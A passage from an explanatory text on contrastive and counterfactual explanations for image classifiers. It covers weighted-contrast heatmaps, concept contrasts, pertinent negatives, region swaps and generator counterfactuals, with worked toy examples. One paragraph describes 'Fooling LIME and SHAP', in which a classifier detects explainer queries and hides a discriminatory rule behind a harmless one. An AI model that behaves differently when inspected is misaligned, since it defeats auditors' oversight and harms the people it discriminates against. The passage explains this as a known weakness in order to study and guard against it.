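The same algebra applies to the method of Prabhushankar and colleagues, whose loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the foil's probability. The gradient of this loss is the weighted contrast for the foil, multiplied by one minus the foil's probability and with the sign reversed. The predicted class counts only in proportion to its share of the probability not assigned to the foil. With dog as the foil, cat has nearly all of that probability, so the question is close to "why cat rather than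 dog?" With bird as the foil, dog has about 12% of it, so the question is closer to "why anything on the list rather than bird?"

Wang and Wang argue that researchers often haven't said whether they were explaining a logit or a probability. Classification models in the programming library PyTorch usually output logits, so standard explanation software explains a logit by default, even for methods designed to explain a probability. In their experiments, explanations of the logit were better at locating the object, while explanations of the probability were better at separating the classes. They recommend choosing between the two based on the purpose of the explanation.

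Weighted contrast is equivalent to explaining the probability when gradients are taken at the input itself, but Integrated Gradients, another common method, averages the gradient along a straight path from the reference to the input. Wang and Wang extend their result to this method by considering networks whose logits grow in proportion to the input. But the softmax does not grow in proportion, so the weights α_s change along the path. For the four-feature classifier, Integrated Gradients on cat's probability, starting from all zeros, gives about 0.16 to fur and 0.39 to whiskers. Fur's share is 29%, compared with less than 2% under weighted contrast, because all three classes are about equally probable near the start of the path and evidence against bird still affects cat's probability there.

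### Do contrastive heatmaps find the right regions?

A heatmap of what separates two classes makes a prediction that researchers can test. If they keep only the regions that favour the runner-up and blur everything else, the runner-up should gain on the winner. Wang and Wang did this with VGG-16, an image network, on five collections of similar-looking classes. They used only photos in which the runner-up had a probability above 0.1, and measured its share of the probability held by the top two classes. With Grad-CAM, the average shares were:

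| Collection | Original photo | Ordinary map | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Aircraft | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 |
| Food | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 |
| Flowers | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 |
| Cars | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 |

Weighted contrast moved the share further in every collection, and the advantage was largest for birds. Wang and Wang also ran the reverse test, keeping only the regions that counted against the runner-up, which should have lowered its share. The share for birds fell to 0.137 with weighted contrast but rose to 0.418 with the ordinary map, slightly higher than when they kept the regions in the runner-up's favour. With the ordinary map, the share rose in the other four collections too. The negative regions of an ordinary map are therefore a poor guide to why the classifier rejected a class.

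In one photo, the network mistook a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar, giving albatross a probability of 0.221 and fulmar 0.731. Blurring the regions that ordinary Grad-CAM marked as evidence against albatross reduced the albatross probability to below 0.05, while blurring those that weighted contrast marked raised it to 0.835.

Blurring is a crude way to remove evidence because a half-blurred photo of a bird doesn't look like a normal photo. Wang and Wang repeated the test with black pixels and with the average colour instead of blur, and got similar results, so it is less likely that the blur itself caused the difference.

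Their other experiment is less convincing. Using nine networks, they changed all 50,000 ImageNet validation images very slightly in the direction given by each attribution. Weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the accuracy most. This is unsurprising, because it points in the same direction as the gradient of that probability, which is the direction of fastest increase for small changes. The more useful finding was that raising the target's logit did not reliably raise its probability or the accuracy, since other logits could rise too.

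### Explaining several classes at once

The methods so far require the user to name a class before getting an explanation. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes explaining all the probable classes together. In one of its examples, a network gave a photo of a screwdriver 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe". The separate Grad-CAM maps for the two classes were almost identical, so a user who saw both could tell that the network had trouble deciding, but not why. After subtraction, the map for screwdriver marked the handle and the map for syringe marked the shaft.

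Contrasts between classes need more care when a photo shows several objects. Another network gave a photo of two musical instruments scores of 0.839 for cello, 0.081 for acoustic guitar, 0.036 for banjo, 0.021 for violin and 0.008 for electric guitar. Cello and violin were competing labels for the instrument on the right, and the other three were for the one on the left. Contrasting cello with all the others would mix two questions, which instrument to label and what to call it.

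Xie and colleagues therefore sort the probable classes into "confusion clusters". They run the network on its training images, list the top classes for each image, and use a statistical model to group classes that often appear on the same lists. Screwdriver and syringe end up close together, although WordNet, the dictionary that supplied ImageNet's classes, places them far apart. Computer mouse and keyboard also form a cluster, because they often appear in the same photo.

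The method then makes maps in two stages. It first takes the map for each cluster and subtracts the map for all the other clusters, which usually locates an object. Within that region, it takes the map for each class and subtracts the map for the other classes in the cluster. In the photo of the instruments, the bottom of the body counted towards cello and against violin, and the middle of the strings did the reverse.

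To test this on 10,000 ImageNet photos, Xie and colleagues deleted the most highlighted pixels and tracked a contrastive score, the probability of the class multiplied by one minus the probability of its competitors. The score should drop quickly if the map is good. With Grad-CAM and a ResNet-50 network, the average drop, reduced by a penalty for highlighting too many pixels, was 0.068 for separate maps, 0.070 for maps that contrasted each class with all the other top classes, and 0.082 for the two-stage maps. Subtraction alone therefore added very little, and most of the gain came from choosing better foils. However, the test favours the two-stage method, because the competitors were the other classes in the same confusion cluster and only that method makes exactly that comparison.

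They also asked 120 students to match pairs of heatmaps with pairs of confusing labels. Half of the students had experience of training image networks and half did not, and each student saw maps from only one method. The results were:

| Type of map | Experienced students | Inexperienced students |
|---|---|---|
| Separate maps | 45% | 40% |
| One-stage contrast | 57% | 51% |
| Two-stage contrast | 83% | 75% |

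Guessing between two labels would be right about 50% of the time, so separate maps did not help the students tell which label was which. This is good evidence that Rudin's husky and flute were not an isolated case. The study used a limited selection of images and label pairs. Its one-stage maps also came from an older method that multiplies maps instead of subtracting them, so we can't tell from the study how much the second stage itself helped.

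### Contrasts in language models

A language model that predicts the next word is also a classifier, with one class for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Much of the evidence in a sentence supports many words at once. In "the cat chased the ...", for example, the final "the" makes nearly every noun more likely. It helps explain why the next word is "mouse" rather than "quickly", but not why it is "mouse" rather than "ball".

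In 2021, Jacovi and colleagues applied the contrast to text classifiers' internal features instead of to a finished heatmap. According to *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026), their method keeps only the components of those features that separate the predicted label from the alternative. It then measures how the contrast responds to changes in highlighted words or human-annotated concepts.

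If a classifier's last layer is linear, the features affect the choice between two labels only along one direction, the difference between the labels' weights. Cat's weights minus dog's are 0 for fur, 2 for whiskers, −3 for long snout and 0 for eyes. A change to the input that doesn't move the features along this direction leaves cat's lead over dog the same, however much it changes the two logits. We can therefore ask whether a particular word or concept affected the choice between two labels without first deciding how to draw a heatmap.

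### Contrasts between concepts

A heatmap can show that the snout separates a bull-mastiff from a boxer, but not whether the network responded to the snout's length, colour or texture. Rudin also objects that knowing which part of an image a network uses doesn't tell us how it uses it. Subtracting one heatmap from another doesn't solve this problem, so some recent work contrasts concepts instead. A concept here is a recurring pattern in a network's hidden layers. Researchers usually illustrate it with pieces of photos that produce it strongly.

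Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, first tried to explain each class on its own. They extracted six concepts per class, illustrated each with a piece of a photo, then joined the six pieces into one picture and checked whether the network labeled it correctly. The picture for Alaskan malamute, a sled dog that resembles the Siberian husky, failed this check. The network scored it 0.14 for malamute and 0.37 for Eskimo dog, so the six concepts described a generic dog.

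For the contrast, they trained a simple linear classifier to separate hidden-layer activity typical of malamutes from activity typical of huskies, and extracted six concepts from the malamute side. The network gave the new picture a score of 0.50 for malamute. Only one of the six concepts showed part of a dog's head. Others showed paws on grass, grass alone, and what looked like the tops of human heads. The contrast apparently revealed a bias in the network, since grass and nearby people don't determine a dog's breed.

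They tested the direction from one class to another more widely by shifting the hidden-layer activity of images along it. They paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with ten random target classes, tried ten sizes of shift, and kept the best. For a standard ResNet-50, the label changed to the target, with an average confidence of at least 0.1, in about 34% of pairs. For a version trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, the figure was about 80%. The standard network failed on about two in three pairs, which is high, especially after choosing the best shift. The classes in a random pair are also mostly dissimilar, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles similar classes like malamute and husky.

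Visser and colleagues keep more of the information that subtraction discards. They describe each class with ten concepts and attribute the difference between the target's and the foil's logits to those concepts. Each concept's contribution has two parts, its effect on the target's logit and its effect on the foil's. In the four-feature classifier, fur would get +3 for supporting cat and −3 for also supporting dog, which adds up to zero. A feature that affected neither class would also get a total of zero, but both of its parts would be zero, so a reader can distinguish it from evidence the classes share.

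In the main example, several concepts that supported "beagle" also supported "English foxhound", which cancelled much of their effect. More concepts clearly favoured beagle over Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confuses with beagle less often. This may help explain why the network confuses the first pair more often. An ordinary ranking of the concepts by importance for beagle would be the same in both comparisons.

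Visser and colleagues then removed the two highest-ranked concepts for 202 pairs of classes. This shifted the difference between the two classes' logits in the predicted direction more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over the ordinary ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil. The researchers advise caution about the exact sizes of the scores, because ten concepts reproduce the network's activity only approximately. In a further test on similar pairs such as beagle and foxhound, removing the most contrastive concepts also changed the evidence for dogs in general, so these concepts did not represent only the difference between the breeds.

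Another method contrasts a photo with a real example of the foil. Schmid, Finzel and Kaidashova (2025), in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, trained a network to distinguish teapots from vases. For a photo of a teapot, their program finds the most similar photo of a vase, lists the concepts relevant in each, and removes those on both lists. In Miller's terms, this answers a bi-factual question, "Why is this one a teapot when that one is a vase?"

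The explanations contained a median of about 17 concepts when they used only the most relevant ones, and about 100 when they used the least relevant. Schmid and colleagues conclude that highly relevant concepts produce simpler explanations, but this result follows partly from the study's design. They divided the concepts into four groups that each held a quarter of the total relevance, and it takes fewer strong concepts than weak ones to make up a quarter. Adding noise to the photos significantly changed the length of the explanations in all four groups, but the paper reports shorter explanations in its results and longer ones in its discussion. Even 17 concepts is a lot for a person to compare, particularly if some have no obvious name.

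### Does a map that separates classes have to be faithful?

Some researchers measure how much the explanations for different classes differ, which is often called contrastivity. This is different from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects how the network reached its output. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) measures contrastivity for language models that classify text as positive or negative. It treats the importance of the words for each class as a probability distribution and calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A higher value counts as better.

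This measure gives odd results even for the cat photo. As shares of the total, the cat attributions are 3/7 for fur, 2/7 for whiskers and 2/7 for eyes, and the dog attributions are 3/5, 0 and 2/5. The divergence of dog from cat is about 0.34, but the divergence of cat from dog is infinite because the whiskers' share is zero for dog. The measure also requires positive shares, so negative attributions, the obvious candidates for evidence against a class, have to be dropped or converted first.

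A more basic problem is that a high score doesn't show that either explanation is right. A program that drew a different random heatmap for every class would score well. So would Max contrast, because its maps for the top two classes are always opposites, whatever the network does. If a network uses nearly the same evidence for malamutes and huskies, faithful maps of the two logits should look similar and score badly. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) place output contrastivity under plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation seems to people. They warn that plausibility and faithfulness don't necessarily go together.

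The same warning applies to Xie and colleagues' student experiment. If the students matched a map of the bottom of the body to "cello" because they know that cellos have large bodies, they would have done so whether or not the network used that feature. The deletion tests are better evidence of faithfulness because they measure the network's response, but their results depend on how the researchers remove evidence and which foil they use for comparison.

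Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's also can't make an unfaithful method faithful. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), cited by Herdt and Otero Baguer, found that some heatmap methods gave similar results for a trained network and for one with random weights. When two classes are nearly tied on every feature, the difference between their heatmaps is small, but software that stretches each heatmap over the full range of colours will make it look as striking as a large one.

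The most direct check is to change the feature that the explanation identifies and see whether the network's preference changes. Herdt and Otero Baguer did this for the human heads that seemed to favour malamute. They pasted a picture of a person into the corner of 60 images that the network had labelled as huskies. The average probability of husky fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and the average probability of malamute rose from 0.203 to 0.265. Pasting a black shape in the same place instead gave 0.342 for husky and 0.189 for malamute, so covering part of the picture was not the cause. They used only one cut-out person, taken from a photo that the network had labelled as a malamute, so the cut-out may have carried some other cue.

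A second check, on a network that detects tumours in tissue samples, gave mixed results. Two of the network's classes were basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and trichoblastoma, which looks very similar. In images of trichoblastoma, Herdt and Otero Baguer masked the 20% of pixels that most favoured trichoblastoma over carcinoma, which raised the average peak score for carcinoma from 0.013 to 0.408. But in images of carcinoma, masking the pixels that most favoured carcinoma over trichoblastoma lowered the scores for both classes.

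## What would have to change for another class to win?

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that the classifier would put in a different class. In the example photo, the whiskers put cat ahead of dog. A heatmap can mark the whiskers, but a counterfactual shows how much the photo would have to change before dog won. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for people who face automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. For example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can act on this or dispute it without understanding a model that may contain millions of variables.

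### The smallest change that works

Training adjusts a network's weights while the data stay fixed. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. The search solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where x is the original input, x′ the changed one, f(x′) the model's output for it, y′ the output the user asks about, and d a measure of distance between the two inputs. The first term grows when the output misses y′, and the second grows as x′ moves away from x. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the program raises it step by step until it finds a good enough solution. Because the result can depend on where the search starts, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points. They suggest offering the different results as alternative explanations.

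Which change counts as smallest depends on the distance. In the four-feature classifier, each unit of whiskers adds two points to cat's lead over dog, and each unit of long snout takes three away. The lead in the cat photo is two points. The cheapest way to bring dog level with cat is different for each of these distances:

| Distance | Whiskers | Long snout |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | 1 → 0.69 | 0 → 0.46 |
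| Sum of absolute changes | no change | 0 → 0.67 |
| Absolute changes, each divided by the feature's usual variation | 1 → 0 | no change |

Squaring penalizes one large change more than two small ones, so the search spreads the change over both features. With absolute changes, it alters only the snout, which moves the lead fastest. The last row assumes that whiskers usually vary by 0.5 in the data and snouts by only 0.1. Removing the whiskers then gives a distance of 2, while lengthening the snout gives 6.7. Wachter and colleagues recommend this third distance as a starting point, with the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from a feature's median) as the measure of variation. All three answers are correct for the same photo and classifier, so a counterfactual depends partly on its designer's choice of distance.

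A poor choice of distance measure can produce impossible results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would give an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, minimizing the sum of squared changes gave a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. When they scaled each feature by its spread in the data, the result was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1.

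The same experiment exposed racial bias in the network. When the search was limited to the two race labels in the data, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. A counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction for that person depends on race, but an unchanged race doesn't show that race is irrelevant, because a counterfactual covers only some of the facts that the output depends on.

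### What has to be absent

The search above may add, remove or alter anything. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) separates what an input contains from what it lacks. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features whose presence is enough for the classification. A pertinent negative is a feature that must stay absent, because adding it would change the class. The terms come from medicine and criminology. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no sputum or chills, a doctor will most likely diagnose flu, so the missing sputum and chills are pertinent negatives.

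In the main image example, a network recognises a handwritten 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5. An ordinary heatmap of the 3 would probably leave this spot unmarked because there is nothing there.

Their contrastive explanations method finds a pertinent negative by looking for the addition δ that minimises

$$c\cdot\max\Bigl\{z_t(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x+\delta),\;-\kappa\Bigr\}+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\bigl\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

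Here t is the original class and z denotes the classifier's scores. The search can only add to the input, so for a white digit on a black background it can only brighten pixels.

The first term is a hinge loss, a penalty that stops falling once it reaches a set level. Suppose we add a long snout of value s to the cat photo. The cat logit becomes 7 − s and the dog logit 5 + 2s. Cat's lead is then 2 − 3s, so dog wins once s exceeds 2/3. The constant κ sets how far ahead the new class should be. With κ = 0.4, the loss stops falling at s = 0.8, where dog leads 6.6 to 6.2.

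The next two terms keep the addition small and sparse. The sum of absolute values, weighted by β, tends to set unnecessary additions to exactly zero, and the sum of squares discourages large ones. In the cat photo, extra fur or eyes would raise the cat and dog scores equally, and extra whiskers would raise the cat score. None of these would bring dog closer to winning, so the search adds only the snout.

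The constant c sets how much changing the class matters relative to keeping the addition small. Dhurandhar and colleagues start with c and β both at 0.1. For the cat photo, with κ at zero and no final term, the snout value that minimizes the objective is then only 0.1, and the label stays "cat". When a search fails, their program multiplies c by ten and tries again. With c at 1, the minimizing value is 2/3.

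The final term discourages unrealistic results. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on digits should rebuild digits well and other images badly, so the difference between x + δ and its rebuilt version roughly measures how unlike a digit x + δ is. With this term, the line added to turn a 4 into a 9 was much clearer. Dhurandhar and colleagues left the term out for brain scans, because they had too few to train an autoencoder, and for invoices, where any combination of features seemed reasonable.

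The search for a pertinent positive uses similar loss terms, but it keeps parts of the input and discards the rest. The loss penalises any result in which another class outscores the original one. For the cat photo, the whiskers alone are enough, since they give cat 2 points and dog and bird none. The fur isn't needed, although it contributes most to the cat logit. With κ at zero, even a faint trace of the whiskers would be enough.

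Dhurandhar and colleagues found that every pertinent positive kept the original class and that adding any pertinent negative changed it. This is little evidence of the explanations' quality, because the program selects only solutions that meet those conditions. In a better test, experts judged explanations for 45 invoices whose fraud risk a network had rated as low, medium or high. They accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives and 90.3% of the pertinent positives. They also accepted 88.2% of the positive features from layer-wise relevance propagation, which has no equivalent of pertinent negatives. The gap between the two methods' positives is about one invoice out of 45.

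The search also determines the foil, because it accepts whichever class takes the smallest change to reach. One invoice was rated medium-risk, so its rating could have moved to low or high. The smallest addition that changed the rating put the vendor on a government list of forbidden parties, which made the invoice high-risk. Someone who wanted to know why the rating wasn't low would need a search for changes that make it low.

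### Absent evidence and evidence against

A pertinent negative is easy to confuse with a feature that counts against the predicted class. In the earlier variant of the cat photo, a slightly long snout took 1.5 points off cat's lead, and an attribution method that keeps signs would mark it as negative evidence. The original photo has no snout, and with the same classifier weights, that absence is a pertinent negative because it is part of the reason cat won.

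Dhurandhar and colleagues argue that people who ask "why cat?" mainly want the evidence for cat, including the absence of certain features, and that evidence against it is secondary. This is reasonable for someone who wants to understand the label. Evidence against it is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the label, since a cat with a long snout is closer to being labelled a dog.

The method also needs a value that means "nothing is here". Black works for a white digit, but Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations*, point out that colour photos have no such value. If an object is darker than its background, brightening its pixels can make it vanish, although the method would count this as adding something. They therefore define addition in terms of attributes, such as glasses, a moustache or a smile in photos of faces. Separate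 classifiers measure each attribute, and the search penalises any change that weakens an attribute relative to the original, such as removing a smile.

This makes the additions easier to name, but the explanation also depends on the attribute classifiers and on who chose the attributes. Some attributes exclude each other. If the list includes both black hair and blond hair, giving a blond person black hair also removes the blond hair attribute.

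### Borrowing parts from real photos

Another way to avoid invented pixels is to copy them from a real photo. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with the photo they want to explain and a "distractor", a photo that the network puts in the foil class. They look for the fewest regions they can copy from the distractor into the first photo to make the network give it the foil's label.

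The network's last convolutional layer describes each photo as a grid of cells. If F is the grid for the original photo and F′ the grid for the distractor, the edited grid is

$$F^* = (1-a)\circ F + a\circ PF'$$

The vector a has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and P rearranges the distractor's cells so that any of them can go in any position. The ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry in the vector. The aim is to replace as few cells as possible.

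Testing every combination would take too long, so the program makes one replacement at a time. For bird photos the grid has 7 by 7 cells, which gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible replacements. The program tries them all, keeps the one that gives the foil the highest probability, and repeats until the foil wins. This does not guarantee the smallest possible set, because two replacements that raise the foil's probability together may do little on their own. The program needed an average of 5.3 replacements when the foil was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one. Goyal and colleagues also replaced the exhaustive search with gradient descent, which found the same solution in about 80% of cases.

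The choice of distractor photo mattered less than the choice of foil. The most important cell in the original photo was the same 78% of the time across different distractors of the same species, compared with 42% across different foil species. The selected cells lay on the bird in 97% of cases, even though the network had not been given the bird's location.

The program was useful for diagnosing errors. The network mistook a red-winged blackbird for a bronzed cowbird in a photo where the red wing spot was hard to see. With red-winged blackbird as the foil, the program copied a red spot from another photo. Other replacements made less sense, such as one that replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The selected cells showed the same body part in both photos only about 20% of the time.

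*Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires both swapped regions to show the same part, and draws on several distractors at once. It reports explanations that were 27% more consistent in matching parts than a competing method's, and about ten times faster to compute. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) notes that distractors are easy to find in existing datasets and that region swaps suit similar classes, where a small difference can decide the label. If only beaks can replace beaks, the pictures will be more sensible, but the rule could hide a network's reliance on something odd, such as the resemblance between a head and a pair of legs.

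*SCOUT* (2020) avoids the search. It makes a map that is strong where the evidence for the predicted class is strong, the evidence for the foil is weak and the classifier is confident. It then makes a second map on a photo of the foil, with the two classes reversed. Together, the maps show which region of the first photo would have to be replaced by which region of the second. The method is related to the gradient-based contrasts but uses two photos instead of one, and it ran 50 to 1,000 times faster than the earlier method on popular networks. Because it skips the search, however, it doesn't establish that exchanging the regions would change the label, whereas Goyal's program continues until the label changes.

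Goyal's composite images of birds can also mislead, because they are only illustrations made after the program has replaced cells in the network's internal grid. The composites use only pixels from real photos, but the edited grid may combine internal activity in a way that no photo would produce.

The same concern applies to the method in *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers* (Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor, 2025), which changes the activity of a network's filters, the pattern detectors in its last convolutional layer. In one photo of a red-winged blackbird, 13 filters were enough to keep the label at 99.8% confidence. Increasing the activity of certain other filters, including one that responds to the bronzed cowbird's red eye, changed the label to bronzed cowbird. The two sets of filters resemble a pertinent positive and a pertinent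 negative, respectively.

### Letting a generator make the change

A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture. Researchers usually train one as a generative adversarial network (GAN) or a variational autoencoder (VAE). If a program changes the code instead of the pixels, the result should still look like the same general kind of picture.

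*CDeepEx* (Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues) uses this to answer "why not class B?" It first finds a code z₀ whose picture closely matches the input, and stores the remaining difference to add back later. It then looks for the nearest code at which the original class A and the foil B are equally likely and every other class is less likely. Without the last condition, the search could stop where A and B are tied but a third class is ahead. The explanation is the difference between the original picture and the new one. When the input was a 4 and the foil was a 9, the difference was the gap at the top of the digit.

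In another case, the method revealed that a network had learned to classify hair colour from eye colour. Feghahati and colleagues note that a change that flips the label exposes a problem in the classifier if it conflicts with what people know about the task. They add that the classifier may still have other problems even when the change looks sensible, since some different change might also flip the label.

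A generator can also alter things that don't affect the classifier's choice. If dogs in its training photos tend to have longer fur than cats, moving the code towards "dog" will probably lengthen both the snout and the fur. Fur doesn't distinguish cat from dog in the four-feature classifier, but a user comparing the two pictures could easily think it did.

In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024) criticise earlier methods for this kind of tangled and widespread change, and allow changes only inside a chosen region, which users can draw themselves. A Schrödinger bridge, a relative of the diffusion models that produce pictures by gradually removing noise, fills in the region while the classifier steers it towards the foil. If a cat photo becomes a "dog" when only the muzzle region may change, then changing that region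 was enough to change the label, though several things within it may have changed.

### Minimal sets of features and concepts

A search for one nearby counterfactual doesn't show whether others exist. Research on formal explanations instead defines the complete set. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives the two central definitions. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation in this formal sense is a minimal set of features that can change the label while the others stay fixed. It doesn't name a foil, because a change to any other class counts.

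For the cat photo, suppose that each feature can take any value from 0 to 1 and that a tie counts as a change. Lengthening the snout or removing the whiskers can each change the label, so each is a contrastive explanation. The only abductive explanation is whiskers at 1 together with snout at 0, because fixing just one leaves the other free to change the label. Fur and eyes appear in neither kind of explanation, because changing them alone can't change the label, and fixing the whiskers and snout is enough to preserve it. The definitions give the missing snout the same status as the whiskers, although an attribution measured from zero assigns the snout zero.

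Programs that check such definitions exactly do not scale well to large networks, and people find sets of pixels hard to interpret. Canizales and colleagues use concepts instead. They describe each concept in words and use CLIP, a network that represents images and captions in a shared space, to find a matching direction in a classifier's hidden activations. They then erase sets of concepts from those activations and check whether the label changes.

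For some photos correctly classified as deer, "forest" alone was a sufficient concept, which suggests that the network could recognise those deer from the background. One contrastive explanation combined "rack" with "industrial", which had a negative strength in the photo. Erasing a concept sets its strength to zero, so erasing "industrial" raises its strength and removes the evidence of its absence. This is close to a pertinent negative, though the program adds no object to the photo.

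With 300 concepts there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, so the researchers need shortcuts. They assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label, which lets them check each set with a single run of the last part of the network. The assumption can fail when a photo contains a concept that counts against its label, and then the guarantee fails too. Canizales and colleagues report evidence for the assumption in their networks.

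Even the complete set of explanations might not help a person much, because it can be very large. For correctly classified cars, one search algorithm found an average of 8 contrastive explanations per photo, and another found about 1,600 with the same method of erasing concepts. The researchers therefore count which explanations recur across many photos with the same label. This is more informative than choosing one at random, but it describes how the network generally behaves and may miss the reason that matters in a particular photo.

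### When the changed input looks like nothing real

The most serious objection to counterfactual explanations for images is that the smallest change that alters the classifier's label is often invisible to people. Tiny changes of this kind are called adversarial perturbations, and they are usually designed to fool a classifier. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial perturbations are counterfactuals, since both are the smallest changes that produce a different output.

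A linear example shows how such small changes can be enough. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. Suppose that each value's weight differs by 0.01 between cat and dog, and that cat leads by 3 points. Shifting every value by 0.002 in the direction that favours dog closes the gap, because 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.002 is slightly more than 3. That shift is about half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Changing fewer values is no more meaningful here. Moving 300 values all the way between 0 and 1 would also close the gap, with almost the same total absolute change, and would produce scattered specks.

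Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual has to come from a world that is possible as well as close, and that more research is needed before counterfactuals can reliably explain image classification.

An adversarial perturbation is an accurate explanation if the question is how easily someone could fool the network. It really would change the label, and users should know if a network has a weakness to invisible specks. But a person who asks why the network labeled a photo "cat" rather than "dog" usually wants to know how it distinguishes ordinary cats from ordinary dogs. Specks that appear in no ordinary photo don't explain that, which is why Feghahati and colleagues search through a generator's codes.

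The problem affects any method that tests a classifier on altered inputs, including those that hide part of a picture and measure the effect. The pertinent positive for the cat photo is a pair of whiskers without the rest of the cat. A deep network's training data would not have included such a picture, so its response might have little to do with how it uses whiskers on a cat. Hase, Xie and Bansal made this argument about feature removal in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). A network's output on unfamiliar inputs can depend on chance factors in training, such as its random starting weights, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data.

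In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues showed that someone could exploit the same gap deliberately. LIME and SHAP are popular methods that estimate each feature's importance from a model's responses to many altered copies of an input. Because these copies often look unlike real data, Slack and colleagues could build a classifier that used an OOD detector to recognise them. The classifier applied a discriminatory rule, based on race for example, to real people and a harmless rule to the altered copies, so the explanations pointed to the harmless feature. A counterfactual search that produces OOD inputs could be open to a similar attack.

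Hase and colleagues propose training the network on inputs with missing features so that it is familiar with them. This makes the tests more meaningful, but it has to be done in advance, and it produces a different network from ordinary training. For an existing network, the alternative is to keep the altered inputs realistic, which is the purpose of both the autoencoder term and the generators. They help, but they rely on a second model to assess realism, and that model can be wrong. An autoencoder may reconstruct an odd picture quite well, and a generator may be unable to produce a rare but genuine one. Deciding whether an altered input is realistic is also a form of OOD detection, with the same kinds of error.

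Researchers can at least check whether their tools alter the classifier's output before they make any intended change. Canizales and colleagues tested an erasure method that first rebuilds the network's hidden activity from a short list of concepts. With VGG-19, an image network, this rebuilding often changed the label even when they erased nothing, so they dropped the method for that network. Feghahati and colleagues had a similar problem, because the closest picture a GAN could produce might get a different label from the original. They added a penalty for this to the search, so that the classifier would at least put the starting picture in the class they wanted to explain.

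## What does a classifier do with an input that belongs to none of its classes?

When an input belongs to none of its classes, a standard classifier still chooses the class with the highest logit, as it does for any other input. The label depends on which of the classifier's learned features the input has, and the confidence can be higher than for a real member of the class.

This happens because the network is trained only to tell the known classes apart. Every training photo for the four-feature classifier shows a cat, a dog or a bird, and training adjusts the network to make the correct class more probable. A whisker detector is useful if it responds to cats but not to dogs or birds. If it also responds to the bristles of a broom, training doesn't correct it, because no training photo shows a broom. Training also doesn't push the network to learn a feature for broom handles.

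Suppose a broom's bristles give it a whisker value of 3 and its other features are zero. The logits are then 6 for cat and 0 for dog and bird, so the classifier labels the broom "cat" with a confidence of about 99.5%, compared with 88.0% for the real cat. The broom's lack of fur and eyes reduces cat's lead over bird, which falls from 7 to 6, but not its lead over dog.

Multiplying the broom's feature values by a constant changes the confidence too:

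| Multiplier | Whiskers | Cat logit | Confidence in "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 0.99999 |

A broom with bristles that are twice as prominent is no more like a cat, but the classifier is almost certain of the label.

### Pictures evolved to fool a network

Real networks make similar mistakes. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce pictures that a network would label with high confidence. The algorithm changes pictures at random and keeps the highest-scoring one for each class. The researchers had hoped the results would be recognizable, but most were not.

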